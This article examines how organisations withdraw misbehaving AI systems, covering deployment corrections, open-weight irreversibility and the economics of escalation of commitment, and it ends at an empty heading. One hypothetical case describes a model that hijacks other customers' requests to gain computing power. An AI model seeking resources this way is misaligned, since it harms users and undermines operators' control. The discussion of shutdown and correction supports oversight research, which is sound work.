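# Escalation of commitment and the practical ability to withdraw a misbehaving AI system

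## What withdrawing an AI system involves

Withdrawing an AI system means ending its use or its supply, either altogether or for some purposes. There is nearly always a technical way to do it. The developer (the organisation that builds the model) can close the interface through which customers reach it, and the deployer (the organisation that uses the model in its own work or products) can disconnect it. But an organisation can have such an off switch and still be unable to use it. A hospital that uses AI to sort patients, for example, may employ nobody who still does this by the old procedure, and the manager who would have to give the order may be the person who argued for the purchase. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists human dependence as one reason a simple off switch may not be enough, since people can have the technical power to stop a system and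 still face strong pressure to keep it running. The paper's argument is conceptual and is not supported by data.

ISACA (2026), a professional association for IT auditors and security staff, polled more than 3,400 people in those and related jobs. Fifty-six percent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 32 percent believed they could do it within an hour, and 7 percent thought it would take longer. Only 12 percent said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly. An auditor who does not know the halting time may have a colleague who does. Such gaps in individual knowledge are less likely to explain the low figure for regular testing, since those tests would probably involve people in these jobs.

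### Rollback, suspension, withdrawal, decommissioning and recall

A rollback replaces the running version of a system with an earlier one, as when OpenAI restored an older GPT-4o in April 2025 after an update made the model flatter users. A suspension stops use while someone examines or repairs a fault. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy in 2023 after the country's data-protection authority objected to its handling of personal data, and reopened it after meeting the authority's demands. Withdrawal is the general term, and it also covers cases such as Meta's removal of Galactica, a language model for scientists, in November 2022 after users showed that it made up papers and facts.

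Decommissioning goes further. It is the planned, permanent removal of a system, its data and the work that depended on it. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations often mistake the technical shutdown for the whole process. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare-benefit claims as possible fraud. Ending its use did little for the roughly 26,000 families the authority had wrongly accused, and by 2021 fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

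A recall is an action by a maker or regulator to repair, replace or take back products that users already have. A carmaker that fixes faulty driver-assistance software in cars it has sold is carrying out a recall, even if it sends the fix over the internet.

The European Union's AI Act gives "recall" and "withdrawal" other meanings. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online edition of the Act's definitions, defines a recall as any measure to return a system to its provider (roughly, the developer), take it out of service or disable it once deployers have it. Withdrawal means only keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Cutting off companies that already use a chatbot is therefore a recall under the Act. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3*, which includes the 2026 amendments, keeps both definitions.

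### Four steps, and who can take them

Withdrawing a misbehaving AI system takes four steps, and no single organisation is well placed to handle all of them. Someone has to notice the misbehaviour, and someone with authority has to decide to act on it. Staff then carry out the withdrawal, and everyone who relied on the system has to manage without it.

A developer that hosts its own model is in the best position to notice faults that appear across many customers. Whoever runs a system can screen inputs and outputs, monitor internal computations and read the model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The deployer can see how the outputs affect patients, claimants or customers. Between the two there may be a cloud reseller, a company that offers the developer's model from its own data centres. Cloud companies know how much computing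 each customer uses but may know little about what the customer does with it (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, *Deployment corrections*, 2023). Regulators mostly depend on reports. The AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A slow loss of accuracy may go on for a long time before it causes any of these.

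A developer can withdraw an AI system from all its customers, while a deployer can only stop its own use. A reseller can stop offering a model, and a regulator can order a stop where the law gives it the power. Each organisation needs someone responsible for the decision. In ISACA's poll, 20 percent of respondents did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm, and 28 percent named the board or executives, who seldom monitor the system themselves.

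When a model runs on the developer's own servers, carrying out the change is usually the easiest step, because the developer can restrict or replace the model for everyone from one place. This is harder when a partner company holds its own copy of the weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to set terms that require such partners to comply with corrections. A deployer can disconnect a hosted model but cannot repair it, and a regulator generally has to order the other parties to act.

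The loss then falls mainly on the deployer and the people it serves. Its severity depends on the fallback, which is whatever people, older version or other supplier take over the work. Frimpong warns that organisations tend to expect human skill to return by itself once the system is gone, and that altered routines and data can also outlast the system. Some of the evidence for this is thin. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring tool that had learned to mark down women, but nobody has published a verified account of how three years of its scores affected recruiters' habits, and Frimpong treats any lasting effect as an inference.

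No one has to take this last step if the developer holds the model back before release. OpenAI chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Because the model was unreleased, no customer's work depended on it yet.

### An early proposal for correcting deployed models

In September 2023, there was little public work on what a developer should do about a dangerous model already in use. O'Brien and colleagues, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, adapted a procedure used by cybersecurity teams to the most capable AI models. They were concerned with catastrophic risk, but most of their tools would also work for less serious faults. They call these tools "deployment corrections" and sort them into five kinds.

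| Kind of correction | What the developer can do |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular people or groups, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Limits on frequency | Cap the number of prompts, automated calls, users or applications |
| Limits on capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take into account, end customers' ability to retrain it, reduce its autonomy |
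| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications, offer only narrower versions, cut off web browsing and other tools |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, power down its servers, destroy it and its data, or bar its return until an independent review approves |

A developer can combine these options. For instance, it might let outside auditors keep retraining a model while removing that function for everyone else. Having so many options makes it easier to act. A developer that can only choose between full service and none will hesitate over an ambiguous warning, but it has less to lose by being wrong if it can halve the permitted number of prompts for a week.

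The procedure around these tools has four stages. In preparation, the developer works out what could go wrong, sets thresholds for action, names who may decide, and agrees fallbacks with customers whose work is critical to safety. It also writes the right to make corrections into its contracts. In monitoring and analysis, staff sort real incidents from false alarms. In execution, the developer alerts authorities and partners, contains the immediate damage, looks for a way to fix the underlying fault, and moves critical customers to their fallbacks. Recovery and follow-up include refunds or credits, outside testing before the model returns, and a review of why earlier checks missed the problem. These stages describe withdrawal from the developer's side, with the deployer's loss handled through arrangements made beforehand and compensation afterwards.

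In one of the proposal's hypothetical cases, a model with internet access starts hijacking other customers' requests at one in the morning to gain computing power. About 15 percent of answers have nothing to do with the question. This exceeds an automatic limit of 3 percent unsatisfactory answers, which cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers, who keep receiving wrong answers at the same rate. By five o'clock the night team has traced the pattern. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without further authorisation. The partial restriction did not protect the essential customers, and the full shutdown depended on someone having delegated the authority in advance. O'Brien and colleagues compare this kind of shared authority to the cord that any worker on Toyota's production lines could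 pull to stop the line.

Emergency shutdown is routine in nuclear reactors and on stock exchanges, but O'Brien and colleagues expect that shutting down an AI model would do more damage downstream than targeted limits would. A shutdown can break customers' applications and send those customers to a competitor, and in some industries an interruption could lead to deaths. A cautious company may also fall behind a less cautious one. O'Brien and colleagues therefore doubt that developers will shut models down when they should without outside support, such as regulation, industry standards or financial incentives. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta removed Galactica after three days, before much else depended on them. Companies may become less willing to withdraw their models as those models spread into other people's products.

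This proposal was illustrated with hypothetical incidents and had not been tested on real ones. It left open who should have the authority to act, which contract terms might interfere, and what harm withdrawing a model would do. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) included the same range of corrections in a broader risk management framework, again as measures developers should prepare.

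### Why nobody can call back released weights

The proposal covers only models to which someone still controls access. Developers of open-weight models give up that control, since anyone may download the weights and then run, copy or alter the model on their own machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore describes such releases as irreversible. Hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can remove a model, which makes it significantly harder for casual users to obtain, but a determined person can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. A developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

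Releasing a model's weights also makes faults harder to notice. Developers can no longer monitor how people use the model or trace misuse to its source (*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, 2026). According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), open-weight models often pass through many stages of modification and redistribution across several jurisdictions, and people have produced thousands of versions of open-weight text models specifically to disable the safeguards.

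Google's model Gemma is a small example. In the autumn of 2025 Google removed it from AI Studio, a website for developers, after Senator Marsha Blackburn complained that it had fabricated criminal allegations against her. According to VentureBeat, Google said that people who were not developers had been asking the model factual questions, and that it was never meant to answer them. Gemma stayed available through Google's programming interface. In a second letter, which her office published in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Blackburn objected that developers had already exported the weights into hundreds of other applications. She was a party to the dispute, but her objection follows from how open weights work, since developers can download them and run their own copies.

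Deployers and cloud companies still have some control. A deployer that runs its own copy can stop running it, and does not risk losing the model because the developer withdraws it. Most large deployments run on cloud companies' computers, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest in an appendix that these companies could help detect harmful deployments and enforce a shutdown, even of a model whose weights are public. They could not shut down copies on private hardware.

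### Which costs should count

An organisation may put off withdrawing an AI system even when withdrawal is possible. Escalation of commitment means continuing or increasing investment in a course of action after evidence that it is failing. Whether this is a mistake depends largely on which costs keep the organisation from stopping.

A sunk cost is money, time or effort that has already been spent and cannot be recovered. A switching cost is the money, time or effort that leaving a system would require, such as rebuilding software, retraining staff, obtaining a new certificate or paying an exit fee. Much of the switching cost comes from workflow dependence, which means that staff, software and procedures no longer work well without the system. The decision to keep or withdraw a system should take into account switching costs but not sunk costs.

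Let *K* be what the organisation has already spent, *B* the future benefit of keeping the system, *H* the future harm, *A* the value of the best alternative and *S* the switching cost. Keeping the system is worth *B* − *H* − *K*, and withdrawing it is worth *A* − *S* − *K*. Since *K* appears in both, it does not affect the choice, and withdrawal is better when *A* − *S* is greater than *B* − *H*.

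Suppose a hospital has spent £4 million on a triage system that now misjudges some urgent cases. Compared with the old manual procedure, the system will bring £1 million of benefit and £1.6 million of harm in each further year. Going back would cost £900,000 once, for retraining and temporary staff. Over one year, keeping the system loses £600,000 and withdrawing it loses £900,000, so the hospital does better to keep it. Over two years, keeping it loses £1.2 million, so withdrawing it is better. Withdrawing is also better within the first year if enough staff have stayed in practice with the manual procedure to bring the cost of going back down to £300,000. None of these comparisons depends on the £4 million already spent, but they depend heavily on the harm to patients and are correct only if the hospital counts that harm in full.

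Sunk costs and switching costs are easy to confuse in real accounts. Money a hospital has spent training nurses to use the system is a sunk cost, but the money it would need to retrain them in the manual procedure is a switching cost. An exit fee is also a switching cost. Instalments the hospital owes whether or not it uses the system should carry no more weight in the decision than sunk costs, even though it has not paid them yet.

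Withdrawing an AI system can also become harder the longer it is in use. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (2026) models a population of workers who choose between AI-assisted and independent work. Experts adopt AI only when it earns them more than their own skill does. Once the population relies on AI, workers return to independent work only if those who try it relearn enough before giving up. Even a temporary advantage for AI can lock the population into using it if the advantage lasts beyond a critical time, which is shorter when skills fade faster. The result is theoretical, but it gives a reason to expect that a withdrawal that was practical in the first year may no longer be practical in the third.

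The sunk-cost effect is a greater willingness to continue something because of what has already been spent on it. An outsider may be unable to distinguish it from a sensible response to switching costs, because organisations that have spent the most on a system have often also built the most around it.

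## When it pays to keep a faulty system

Whether to withdraw a faulty system depends partly on how long it would otherwise stay in use. Withdrawal pays when the system's monthly loss compared with a replacement, multiplied by the months of use remaining, exceeds the switching cost.

Suppose an AI system costs its deployer $30,000 a month more than a replacement would, and costs outsiders, such as wrongly rejected applicants, $200,000 a month. Switching costs $600,000. A deployer that counts only its own money gains by switching only if the system would otherwise run for more than 20 months. If it also counts outsiders' losses, switching pays off after about 2.6 months. If the deployer plans to close the whole service in a year, it saves $240,000 by keeping the faulty system until then, while outsiders lose $2.4 million.

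The deployer may also hope for a repair. Suppose the developer is working on a patch that has probability *p* of fixing the fault within a month, and the deployer will switch if the patch fails. Waiting then costs one month's loss plus (1 − *p*) × $600,000.

| Chance that the patch works | Cost of waiting, deployer only | Cost of waiting, outsiders included | Cost of switching now |
|---|---|---|---|
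| 50 percent | $330,000 | $530,000 | $600,000 |
| 30 percent | $450,000 | $650,000 | $600,000 |
| 10 percent | $570,000 | $770,000 | $600,000 |

When *p* is 50 percent, waiting is better in both calculations, so keeping a system known to be harmful can be the right decision even for someone who cares about everyone it harms. When *p* is 30 percent, waiting is still better for the deployer, but switching now is better once losses to outsiders are included. In general, waiting is better when *p* is greater than the monthly loss divided by the switching cost. That ratio is 5 percent for the deployer alone and about 38 percent with outsiders included.

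The same reasoning can keep a deployer waiting for a long time. If each month's patch has a 10 percent chance of working, a fix takes ten months on average. The expected cost of waiting for it is $300,000 for the deployer, half the price of switching, and $2 million for outsiders.

### Why firms stay through losses

Economists have a general explanation for this kind of waiting. In the textbook theory, a firm closes when the price falls below average variable cost, its running cost per unit. Dixit (1992) observed in *Investment and Hysteresis* that real firms absorb operating losses for long periods, and that the price can fall well below this level before they leave the market. The explanation draws on financial options, which give their owner the right, but not the obligation, to act later. *Investment under uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) develops the approach at book length.

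A firm that is still running can choose to close, but reopening would cost money. Suppose the price has just fallen to the firm's break-even level. Staying open for another month costs nothing on average, and it keeps the firm in business if the price recovers. If the price falls further, the firm can close then. It should therefore close only when its losses are large enough to outweigh the chance of a recovery.

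Uncertainty has a similar effect on entry. Dixit noted that firms hold back from investing until the price is well above long-run average cost. Between the price at which a firm would enter and the price at which it would leave, it keeps doing what it was doing before. Economists call this hysteresis. It means a deployer can have good reason to keep an AI system that it would not buy today.

In symbols, let *V*(*x*) be the value of carrying on when conditions are *x*, including the value of being able to leave later, and let *S* be the cost of leaving. The firm should leave when *V*(*x*) falls to −*S*. Finding that point takes a model of how *x* changes. Lambrecht and Myers (2007), in *A Theory of Takeovers and Disinvestment*, solved one for a firm in a declining industry, where closing releases capital instead of costing money. The firm has capital *C* and fixed running costs *f*, and earns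 *Cx* − *f* a year when demand is *x*. Demand drifts at a rate *µ*, which is negative, and fluctuates at random with volatility *σ*. The interest rate is *r*. The best level of demand at which to close is

*x*\* = [*m* / (1 + *m*)] × (*C* + *f*/*r*)(*r* − *µ*) / *C*,

where *m* is the positive solution of ½*σ*²*m*(*m* + 1) − *µm* = *r*.

The part after the multiplication sign is the demand at which running the firm forever would be worth as much as its capital. A firm that had to choose once and for all would close at that level. The fraction in front lowers the threshold because the firm can put off the choice, and the fraction shrinks as demand becomes more volatile. In the paper's numerical example, capital is 100, fixed costs are 1, the interest rate is 5 percent, and demand falls by 2 percent a year with volatility of 20 percent. The once-and-for-all threshold is 0.084 and the fraction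 is 0.47, so the firm should close when demand reaches 0.039. At that point it earns about 2.9 a year on capital that could earn 5 elsewhere. Doubling the volatility lowers the threshold to about 0.023.

Uncertainty can sometimes favour withdrawal. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled a research project whose results and market were both unpredictable. In the model, a firm may do best to abandon the project before it reaches the ordinary break-even point, sometimes while its expected profit is still positive. Keeping a faulty system running while a team looks for a fix is somewhat similar, because the team may never find one.

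The argument for waiting also depends on how hard it is to restart the system. Lambrecht and Myers assume that closure is irreversible. Decommissioning an AI system nearly is, but a deployer that disconnects a hosted model can often reconnect it within days and loses little by suspending it. Suppose that the deployer in the example can go back to a manual procedure that harms nobody and costs $100,000 a month more than a replacement. With a 30 percent chance of a patch, suspending the system for a month costs $520,000. That is less than switching now ($600,000) or leaving the system running ($650,000, including costs to others). The deployer would still rather leave it running, because it would bear only $450,000 of the $650,000.

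### Dilemmas, errors and the information in past spending

An organisation that persists may not know yet whether its project has failed. Bowen (1987), in *Dilemmas Within Decisions to Recommit Resources to a Course of Action*, argued that subjects in earlier escalation studies may have been responding to ambiguous results rather than true failure. Investing more can be a sensible response to ambiguous results. Bowen gave 208 students an investment task. Those who saw the results as clearly negative stopped investing, while those who found them ambiguous invested more. Students who had a standard to judge by also reinvested less when results fell below it, and *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment* later reported the same pattern in a laboratory task about marketing software.

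This fits the early weeks of many AI faults quite well. A hospital may have a few complaints and a small drop in accuracy, which could come from the model or from a change in the patients. Another month of use would help the hospital tell which. But Bowen's defence depends on how the decision-maker perceives the evidence, and someone who argued for the purchase may find it ambiguous for longer than a newcomer would.

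Costs are also easy to put on the wrong side of the comparison. *A Return to the Dynamics of Escalation and Withdrawal Behavior* (Bowen and Radzicki, 1991) uses the example of Expo 86, the world's fair in Vancouver, which was first projected to cost $78 million. By the time planners had settled on a larger fair, the budget was $802 million and they expected a deficit of $311 million, which they set against a consultant's forecast of $2.8 billion in economic activity. In April 1984 the chairman, Jim Pattison, recommended cancelling the fair unless the construction unions quickly accepted a settlement. He estimated that cancelling would mean writing off about $80 million and facing some lawsuits, compared with about $950 million for continuing to the end of 1985. Cancelling would also be an international embarrassment. The fair went ahead.

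Bowen and Radzicki propose comparing the net benefit of completing a project with the net benefit of stopping it. This is close to the rule for withdrawing a system, except that they count money already spent as a cost of stopping. In the case of Expo, the lawsuits and embarrassment should count against cancelling, but the write-off should not, to the extent that it recorded money already spent.

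Past spending can still be relevant as evidence. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010) argue in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?* that it is rational in a broad range of situations to let sunk costs influence a decision, because of the information they carry, concern for reputation, or limits on money and time. They carry information, for example, when a project's finishing date is unknown, because the time it has already taken helps predict how long it will take in all.

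For a faulty AI system, this information is often a reason to withdraw the system. Suppose engineers think there is an 80 percent chance that the fault can be patched and that, if it can, each month's patch has a 62.5 percent chance of working. The first patch then has a 50 percent chance of working. If it fails, the fault is more likely to be incurable, so the second patch has only a 37.5 percent chance. If the failures continue, the chance falls to 22.5 percent for the third patch, about 11 percent for the fourth and less than 5 percent for the fifth. With the costs in the example, withdrawing the system is the better choice after one failed patch by the full count, but only after four by the deployer's own count.

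Past spending can also inform people who have forgotten, or never knew, why a project began. *Mnemonomics* (2011) develops a theory of this effect for a decision-maker with limited memory. Organisations have this problem whenever staff leave. A new manager who finds that a predecessor spent $2 million on a system can reasonably infer that the predecessor expected a lot from it. The inference is weak if the original business case is on file, and weaker still if a year of results has since contradicted it.

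Reputation can be a reason to keep a faulty system, most clearly in dealings between firms. A deployer that drops every new system at the first fault may find that suppliers no longer want to build anything specially for it. Budget limits can be another reason. An organisation that has used up its budget may be unable to pay for a replacement, even one that would save money in the long run. In that case past spending has left it with fewer choices, and keeping the system is not evidence that it is attached to it.

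These explanations make a bias even harder to diagnose from behaviour alone. Radzicki, Bowen and colleagues (1988), in *The Dynamics of Escalation Phenomenon*, built a simulation that produces escalation without any error by the decision-maker. Guenzel (2020) points out that people who pay more for something also tend to value it more. They would use it more even if they ignored the price, so a link between spending and persistence does not establish that the spending caused the persistence.

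*Stochastic Model for Sunk Cost Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and colleagues, 2021) defines a sunk-cost error exactly. An unbiased person continues when the expected payoff from continuing is above zero. A biased person who has already spent *K* continues when it is above −*bK*, where *b* measures the strength of the bias. The paper's example is a slot machine that pays $10 with probability one third and costs $3 for the first round and $4 for the second. The first round is worth playing, but the second loses 67 cents on average. If *b* is one third, a player who has lost $3 in the first round feels that quitting would cost $1, and so plays again.

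If the deployer in the earlier example has spent $2 million and has a bias of 0.2, leaving feels as if it costs $1 million instead of $600,000. The deployer then keeps the system unless it expects the system to run for more than 33 months, even though leaving would save money if the system were expected to run for more than 20. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that people who are unaware of their bias can lose far more than this in longer sequences of choices, because they always expect to stop after one more step. People who are aware of it may refuse to start, even when they could have profited by starting and stopping in time.

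### Harm to outsiders and managers' careers

A deployer can calculate correctly and still keep a system it ought to withdraw, because others bear most of the loss. In the example, the deployer bears $30,000 of a monthly loss of $230,000, or 13 percent. Making it pay for some of the rest may not change its decision. If the chance of a patch is 30 percent, the deployer would have to pay for more than three quarters of the harm to outsiders before withdrawing the system now became cheaper than keeping it.

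The harm may also be impossible to undo. Option theory favors keeping choices open when the future is uncertain, but it matters whose choices stay open. A benefits office that waits for a patch can still withdraw the system later, but claimants who lose their homes in the meantime cannot get back to where they were. Treating their loss as a monthly sum that compensation could later cancel understates it and makes waiting look better than it is.

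Inside the organisation, the person deciding may bear even less of the loss. Lambrecht and Myers show how this delays closure even when managers make no errors. In their model, managers can keep some of the firm's cash while it runs, but the capital released by closing goes to the shareholders. Shareholders can force the managers out, but organising is expensive, and in the numerical example they would recover only 70 percent of the firm's value. Managers therefore pay out just enough to keep shareholders from acting, and count only 70 percent of the released capital when deciding whether to close. Replacing the first *C* in the formula with 0.7*C* lowers the demand at which the firm closes from 0.039 to 0.029. Towards the end, managers even put in their own money, hoping for a recovery.

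Paying managers to close sooner helps less than one might expect. In the example, shareholders would have to give managers 30 percent of the released capital to get them to close at the best point. Lambrecht and Myers prove that shareholders never gain by offering enough to achieve this, and with these numbers their formula implies that shareholders should offer nothing. Contracts are also hard to write when closing takes a series of small decisions. Enough debt can lead managers to close at the right point, because interest payments reduce what they can keep. A takeover by an investor who closes the firm at once can also bring closure at the right point.

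Few people who manage an AI system can keep its cash flow for themselves, but they have careers to protect, and withdrawing a system they chose can look like admitting a mistake. Boot (1992), in *Why Hang on to Losers?*, models managers who care about their reputations and know more than outsiders about the prospects of investments they started. Because everyone can see whether they sell, they sell too little. Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut (1989), in *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect*, also explain escalation by reputation and unequal information. Escalation can be rational for the manager, so McAfee and colleagues' reputational defence of honouring sunk costs may justify the manager's choice without justifying the organisation's.

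Cho and Cohen (1997) studied large corporate divestitures between 1983 and 1987 and found signs that managers keep losing units for as long as they can obscure the poor performance. The manager of an AI system can obscure its performance too, for example by reporting average accuracy across all cases when the errors fall on one group, or by merging the system's costs into a larger software budget. If concealment is part of the problem, more open reporting should help. Berg, Dickhaut and Kanodia (2009) reach a similar view from experiments in *The role of information asymmetry in escalation phenomena*.

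All of this can happen even when managers are honest. *A Theory of Ex Post Rationalization* (Eyster, Li and Ridout, 2022) models people who adjust their preferences or beliefs so that a past mistake no longer looks like one. For example, someone who paid $100 for a basketball ticket drives 60 miles through a snowstorm to the game after deciding that basketball is more exciting than it seemed before. They would have stayed at home if the ticket had been free. The theory predicts this behaviour only when people can find a plausible justification. If the $100 had bought a financial contract that would now lose another $20 when exercised, its owner would let it expire, because they couldn't plausibly claim to prefer less money.

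Option value provides a plausible story of this kind. The deployer in the example only needs to believe that the next patch has a better than 5 percent chance of working, which would be hard to refute. The belief may be true, and it is more credible if someone wrote the estimate down before the last patch failed and lowered it afterwards.

### When waiting makes leaving more expensive

Leaving an AI system often becomes more expensive over time. Staff skills fade, the older software may stop working with newer databases, and the supplier that might have taken over may sign other customers. The calculations so far assume instead that the cost of leaving stays constant. Lambrecht and Myers make a similar assumption, since the firm in their model recovers the same capital whenever it closes. A deployer that keeps its option to leave but doesn't maintain the fallback may find the option worthless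 by the time it wants to use it.

A small increase in the cost of switching can change the decision. With an even chance of a patch, waiting is $70,000 cheaper than leaving now in the example's full count. Leaving now becomes cheaper if a month's delay would raise the cost of switching from $600,000 to more than $740,000. For a deployer that counts only its own money and sees a 10 percent chance of a patch, an increase of about $33,000, less than 6 percent, is enough to make leaving now cheaper. If that deployer instead pays $20,000 a month to keep a few people in practice with the old procedure, and this holds the switching cost at $600,000, waiting costs it $590,000, slightly less than leaving now.

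## Experiments on sunk costs and escalation

It is usually hard to tell from records of real decisions whether past spending made someone persist, because people also spend more on what they value. Experimenters can address this by randomly assigning how much each person has spent. If two groups have the same future prospects but choose differently, the difference must come from their past. However, it is hard to give both groups the same prospects, and some of the best-known experiments do not quite achieve this.

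### Staw's investment task

Most of this research builds on *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, an experiment that the organisational psychologist Barry Staw published in 1976. About 240 business students each played a financial executive at a company with falling profits. The company had $10 million for research and development and had to give it all to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. Some students studied the divisions' past results, chose which to fund and wrote a short justification. The others read that a previous executive had made the choice.

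The next part of the story was set five years later. Some students learned that the chosen division had recovered while the other kept losing money, and the rest learned the opposite. Every student then divided another $20 million between the two divisions, and Staw measured how much went to the one that had received the first $10 million.

In Staw's experiment, students gave far more money to a failing division when they had chosen it themselves than when someone else had. They also gave more to their own choice when it had failed than when it had succeeded. Staw explained this as self-justification, since moving the money elsewhere would have meant admitting that the first choice was wrong.

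All the students faced the same sunk cost of $10 million, so the experiment measures the effect of responsibility, not spending. If the result holds for AI systems, the manager who argued for a system is badly placed to decide whether to withdraw it. But the task has no right answer. Research money might do the most good in a struggling division, and a student's original reason for picking Consumer Products may still have held after five bad years.

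Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (Economics and Business Review, 2021) reported a Polish version with 365 participants, most aged 18 to 26. Responsibility made no difference. Participants gave more to a chosen product when it was doing well, whoever had chosen it. Only 11 percent split the money equally, which suggests that most were paying attention.

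However, Białek and colleagues left out the written justification because they thought writing one might affect memory as well as commitment. Writing a justification may also have helped make Staw's students feel responsible. Białek and colleagues had enough participants to detect a fairly small difference between two halves of the sample, but they could more easily have missed an effect confined to one of the four groups.

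The earlier attempts they list also disagree. One found escalation in simulated management decisions, another found none in marketing, and a third found it among German participants but not Chinese ones. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the Polish failure and one mixed result. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), which was preregistered, found partial support for Staw. Responsibility may well matter, but it can't be counted on to produce escalation every time.

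### Aircraft, ski trips and theatre tickets

In *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, Arkes and Blumer (1985) tested the effect of past spending itself in ten experiments, nine of which were short written problems for college students. In one, the reader is the president of an airline company with a $10 million project to build a plane that conventional radar cannot detect. When the project is 90 percent complete, another firm starts selling a radar-evading plane that is faster and far more economical. Forty-one of 48 students (85 percent) said they would spend the last 10 percent of the money. In a second version, nothing has been spent, and an employee suggests using $1 million to build such a plane. Only 10 of 60 students (17 percent) said they would spend the money.

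The two versions differ in more than past spending. In the first, another $1 million completes a $10 million plane. In the second, $1 million is the full price of the plane, which might be worse. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and ran the second version again with a price of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 students said yes. But these students had to pay ten times as much as the first group for a comparable plane. No group was offered a $10 million plane for $1 million without having already paid for most of it, so the attraction of a nearly finished project may explain part of the difference.

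Later researchers call this attraction the project completion effect. A deployed AI system is already finished, so the effect should matter less there, except when engineers say a repair is nearly ready.

People were also more optimistic about a project when money had already been spent on it. Arkes and Blumer asked other students how likely the plane was to succeed financially. Those told the project was 90 percent complete put the chance at 41 percent on average, and those told it had not been started put it at 34 percent. The experiment could not establish whether people wanted to invest because they were optimistic or became optimistic because they wanted to invest. In either case, a forecast from a project's owners may be inflated by what they have already spent.

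When Arkes and Blumer described the company in the third person, fewer students wanted to finish the plane, but 37 of 58 (64 percent) still did. Only 2 of 37 (5 percent) would have started it. An outsider who reviews a failing system may therefore be less attached to it than its owner but still give weight to what the owner spent.

The ski-trip problem seems to isolate sunk cost better. Students imagined that they had bought a $100 ticket for a ski trip to Michigan and a $50 ticket for one to Wisconsin, which they expected to enjoy more, and then discovered that both trips were on the same weekend. They could not return either ticket. Thirty-three of 61 students (54 percent) chose Michigan. Arkes and Blumer took this as evidence that the larger sunk cost had influenced the students' choices.

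Two of their other experiments make that conclusion less certain. In one, the reader wins a free choice between the same two trips and learns what they normally cost. Forty-four of 86 students (51 percent) chose Michigan, although they had paid nothing. Arkes and Blumer reported this as a test of whether spending one's own money strengthens the effect, and found no significant difference. A simpler explanation is that many students took the higher price as a sign of a better trip, despite the stated preference for Wisconsin.

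The other experiment tested whether economics teaching helps people ignore sunk costs. Of the 181 students who answered the original ski-trip question, only 61 (34 percent) chose Michigan. Economics teaching made no detectable difference, even for students whose economics lecturer had covered sunk costs that term before handing out the question in class.

The theatre experiment involved real money. The first 60 people who came to buy season tickets for the Ohio University Theater were randomly charged the full price of $15, $13 or $8. Arkes and Blumer excluded six people who bought as couples and counted how many tickets the other 54 used.

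| Price paid | Tickets used, first five plays | Tickets used, last five plays |
|---|---|---|
| Full price | 4.11 | 2.28 |
| $2 discount | 3.32 | 1.84 |
| $7 discount | 3.29 | 2.18 |

In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used more tickets than either discount group, but by the second half the groups no longer differed significantly. This is weak evidence that the sunk-cost effect occurs outside the laboratory, though it is often cited as proof. Each group had fewer than 20 people. The differences reached significance only in one-tailed tests, which count a difference only in the predicted direction, and the discount had no significant effect over the whole season. A $7 discount also reduced attendance no more than a $2 discount did, though it left a much smaller sunk cost.

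Another of their problems resembles the choice between keeping a system and replacing it. The owner of a printing company has spent $200,000, in one version on delivery trucks and in the other on a new printing press. A week later, a bankrupt competitor offers a press for $10,000 that is 50 percent faster than the owner's current one and costs half as much to run. In the truck version, 49 of 64 students (77 percent) would buy it, compared with 43 of 81 (53 percent) in the press version. Some who refused wrote that they already had a good, new and expensive press. A company that installed an AI system last month could turn down a better one for the same reason, even if switching is cheap.

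### Why past spending might have this effect

Arkes and Blumer offer two explanations. The first comes from prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point, and each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before.

Suppose, for illustration, that the felt size of a gain or loss is the square root of the amount in millions of dollars. Someone who has lost $9 million feels a loss of 3. They can pay another $1 million for a 9 percent chance of getting $10 million back, which would return them to zero. The gamble loses $100,000 on average, but its felt value is 0.91 × (−3.16), or about −2.88, which is better than the −3 of stopping. For someone who starts from zero, the same gamble has a felt value of 0.91 × (−1) + 0.09 × 3, or −0.64, so they would turn it down.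 The first person would also turn it down if they treated the $9 million as gone and started again from zero.

The second explanation is that people do not want to look wasteful. In one problem the reader buys a frozen dinner for $3 and then an identical one for $5, cooks both, and can eat only one. Neither choice involves any risk or further spending. Sixty-six students had no preference, 21 chose the $5 dinner and 2 chose the $3 dinner. Throwing away the more expensive meal apparently seemed more wasteful to about a quarter of them. An organisation that has paid for a licence until the end of the year may likewise keep using a faulty system to get its money's worth.

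### How large the effect is

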